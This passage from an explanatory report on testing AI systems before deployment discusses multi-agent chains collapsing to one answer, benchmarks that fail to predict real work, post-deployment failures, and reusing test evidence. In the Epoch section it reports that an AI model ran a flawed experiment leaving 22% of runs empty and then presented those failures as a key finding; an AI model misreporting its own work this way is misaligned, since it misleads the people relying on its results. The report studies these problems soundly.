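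When tokens were again chosen at random, longer chains of agents often moved towards giving every case the same answer. At 50 agents, one small model denied 30 of the 32 real applicants and a slightly larger one referred 30 of them, so both scored 0.21. In the invented cases, the smaller model's consistency fell from 91% with one agent to 75% with five, then rose to 88% with forty. But by then differentiation had fallen from 0.32 to 0.09, and the system was escalating all eight cases of possible money laundering, including those it had previously cleared.

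Few banks would give credit decisions to such small models, or to a chain of 50 agents. Adding agents also gave the system more text to process, so the length of the chain may not be the cause. The differentiation scores are also unstable with so few cases. One rose from 0.21 to 0.41 when Han recalculated it using three runs instead of five. A commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, also lost 68% of its differentiation in the longest chain Han tested it with, but the evidence that this would happen in a real bank is weak.

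The argument about single-answer systems doesn't depend on those results, and the check takes little effort. If the landlord's assistant answers every difficult email with "an officer will call you", it will be very consistent and never promise the wrong repair. The landlord would notice this problem as soon as the check included emails that need a definite yes or no.

A high differentiation score doesn't mean the decisions are right. With ten agents at a temperature of zero, the small model denied 15 of the real applicants, referred 15 and approved 2, for a score of 0.80. The statistical model had approved 10, so the two must have disagreed on at least eight applicants. Decisions that produce a low score may be right, for example if every applicant in the test should be refused.

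### Two models that tie on benchmarks but not at work

Organisations often choose a model by its benchmark scores, which assumes that the results carry over to their own tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes an index combining many benchmarks, tested this assumption on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but on Epoch's work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

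The tasks come from jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, an October round with earlier models had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short research articles. People graded the outputs by hand against the items they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model, so even 82% is a fail. None of the six models met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

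The percentages don't show how much work remains. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that models may be earning their scores on the easier items. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too little space to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Such an output could score well for its code and charts but still mislead anyone who relied on it.

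In November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Epoch's test has only 11 tasks, so the 17-point gap between the two models is uncertain. If the gap varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about 0 to 34 points. All the tasks come from one research organisation, and Epoch removes those that models have mastered. For example, it dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. The average therefore covers only the part of Epoch's work that is still hard for models.

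Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used different tasks from Epoch's and found a different winner. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. The two results are consistent, because a model can be better at one kind of work and worse at another. An average can hide these differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the previous OpenAI model scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, the OpenAI model scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

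The landlord could look for a benchmark close to its own work, but it may not find one. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate because they wanted fields where the most advanced models would matter most. Benchmarks can still help the landlord draw up a shortlist of models, but to choose between them it would need to test them on its own emails.

### Systems that passed their tests and failed in use

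An organisation's own tests can also fail to predict what happens in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, reviewed 28 deployments in fields including education, healthcare, software and law, and identified three recurring problems:

- **The score measures the wrong thing.** Coding assistants that do well on programming tests introduced security flaws in about 40% of solutions in one study. A fluent legal brief may cite cases that don't exist.
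- **The test ends too soon.** Students finish more exercises with a chatbot's help, but may remember less when they work without it.
- **The average hides a group.** A tenant-screening score, SafeRent, obscured disparities by race and between applicants with and without housing vouchers.

Mondal and Bhardwaj would instead measure how much a system changes what people can do. They would compare people's abilities before and after using it, for each group of users and over time. For the landlord, that could mean checking whether officers who have used the assistant for six months can still spot an invalid refusal without it. This is a much better test of lasting benefit than the quality of a draft, but it is too slow to finish before the first approval.

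The review argues for a change in methods and uses its cases to illustrate the problem. It has no comparison group of deployments in which tests predicted the results well, so it doesn't show how often tests mislead. It also gives inconsistent counts of its cases, with a later passage referring to 25. Several of the systems don't use generative AI, including SafeRent and a hospital model that missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong internal results.

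In a VentureBeat survey in August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release had seen at least one system pass and then cause a failure that affected customers in the previous 12 months (Plumb, 2026). In an earlier survey of 157 companies, the figure was half, and the most common complaint about evaluations was that they didn't match real-world outcomes (VentureBeat, 2026).

The August survey's 140 respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and companies that had suffered a failure may have been keener to answer. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, reports that in October 42% of those who test had seen failures slip through, and that about half of these reached customers. That is roughly 21%, compared with 61% in August. Such a large drop in failures over a 12-month period is implausible,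 so the questions or the respondents probably changed. Kota also writes that the surveys repeatedly find 42% to 52%, a range that excludes the August figure.

Even if accurate, the 61% figure would be weak evidence of the quality of any one test. A company that released 20 AI features in a year, each with a 5% chance of failing customers after passing its tests, would have a 64% chance of at least one such failure. The surveys also include no comparable rate for companies that don't test, so they aren't evidence that testing is useless.

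### The case for reusing evidence

If every task needs a full set of new tests, experts have to write and grade the answers for each one, and tenants wait longer for a service that might help them. Marshall notes that a new best model arrives every few months. If each assessment takes that long, the landlord may keep using an older model that makes more mistakes.

The landlord can reuse some evidence without assuming that two tasks are identical, for example by giving old results less weight than new ones. Suppose the assistant made 24 errors in 400 repair drafts, and the landlord now wants to use it for emails about shared stairwells and gardens. The officers and the 10% limit are the same. In a new test of 100 drafts, the assistant makes 6 errors.

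| Weight given to the old results | Equivalent evidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 errors in 100 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| A quarter | 12 errors in 200 | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Half | 18 errors in 300 | 3.8% to 9.3% |

The assistant meets the limit at half weight but just misses it at a quarter. The landlord should therefore choose the weight before it sees the new results, as it should with an acceptance threshold. No formula gives the right weight, but the comparison of inputs, configuration, users and review can help justify one.

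A small check can also show that the old results don't apply. If the error rate on the new emails were still 6%, the landlord would have only about a 3% chance of finding five or more errors in 30 drafts. Finding that many would therefore be a good reason to stop relying on the repair results. If the rate had risen to 20%, the check would find five or more errors about three times in four. It would often miss a smaller rise, so it suits uses where officers can easily correct a mistake.

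Tests are usually easier to reuse than results. The landlord can rerun the same emails without paying experts for new answers, as long as the old answers are still right. Kota recommends recording which changes should trigger a rerun of each test. For a test of whether private documents leak into answers, these include a new model, a rebuilt search index and new access rules.

Several landlords could also share a reference set, which would address the shortage of different tasks. If ten landlords each contributed 50 emails, all of them could test on 500. Mondal and Bhardwaj call for shared datasets from real deployments, along with reporting standards like those for medical trials. Each landlord would still need to check the answers against its own repairs policy and add some of its own emails. The group would have to keep part of the set private so that suppliers could not tune their products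 to the test.

Sharing test results is most attractive when many organisations use the same system. In US mortgage filings from the six largest reporting states, Han found that two underwriting systems evaluated between 78% and 90% of automated credit decisions each year from 2019 to 2023. A careful test of a system that common could save thousands of lenders from repeating the same basic checks. But if the supplier changed the system, the shared results could become outdated for all of them at once.
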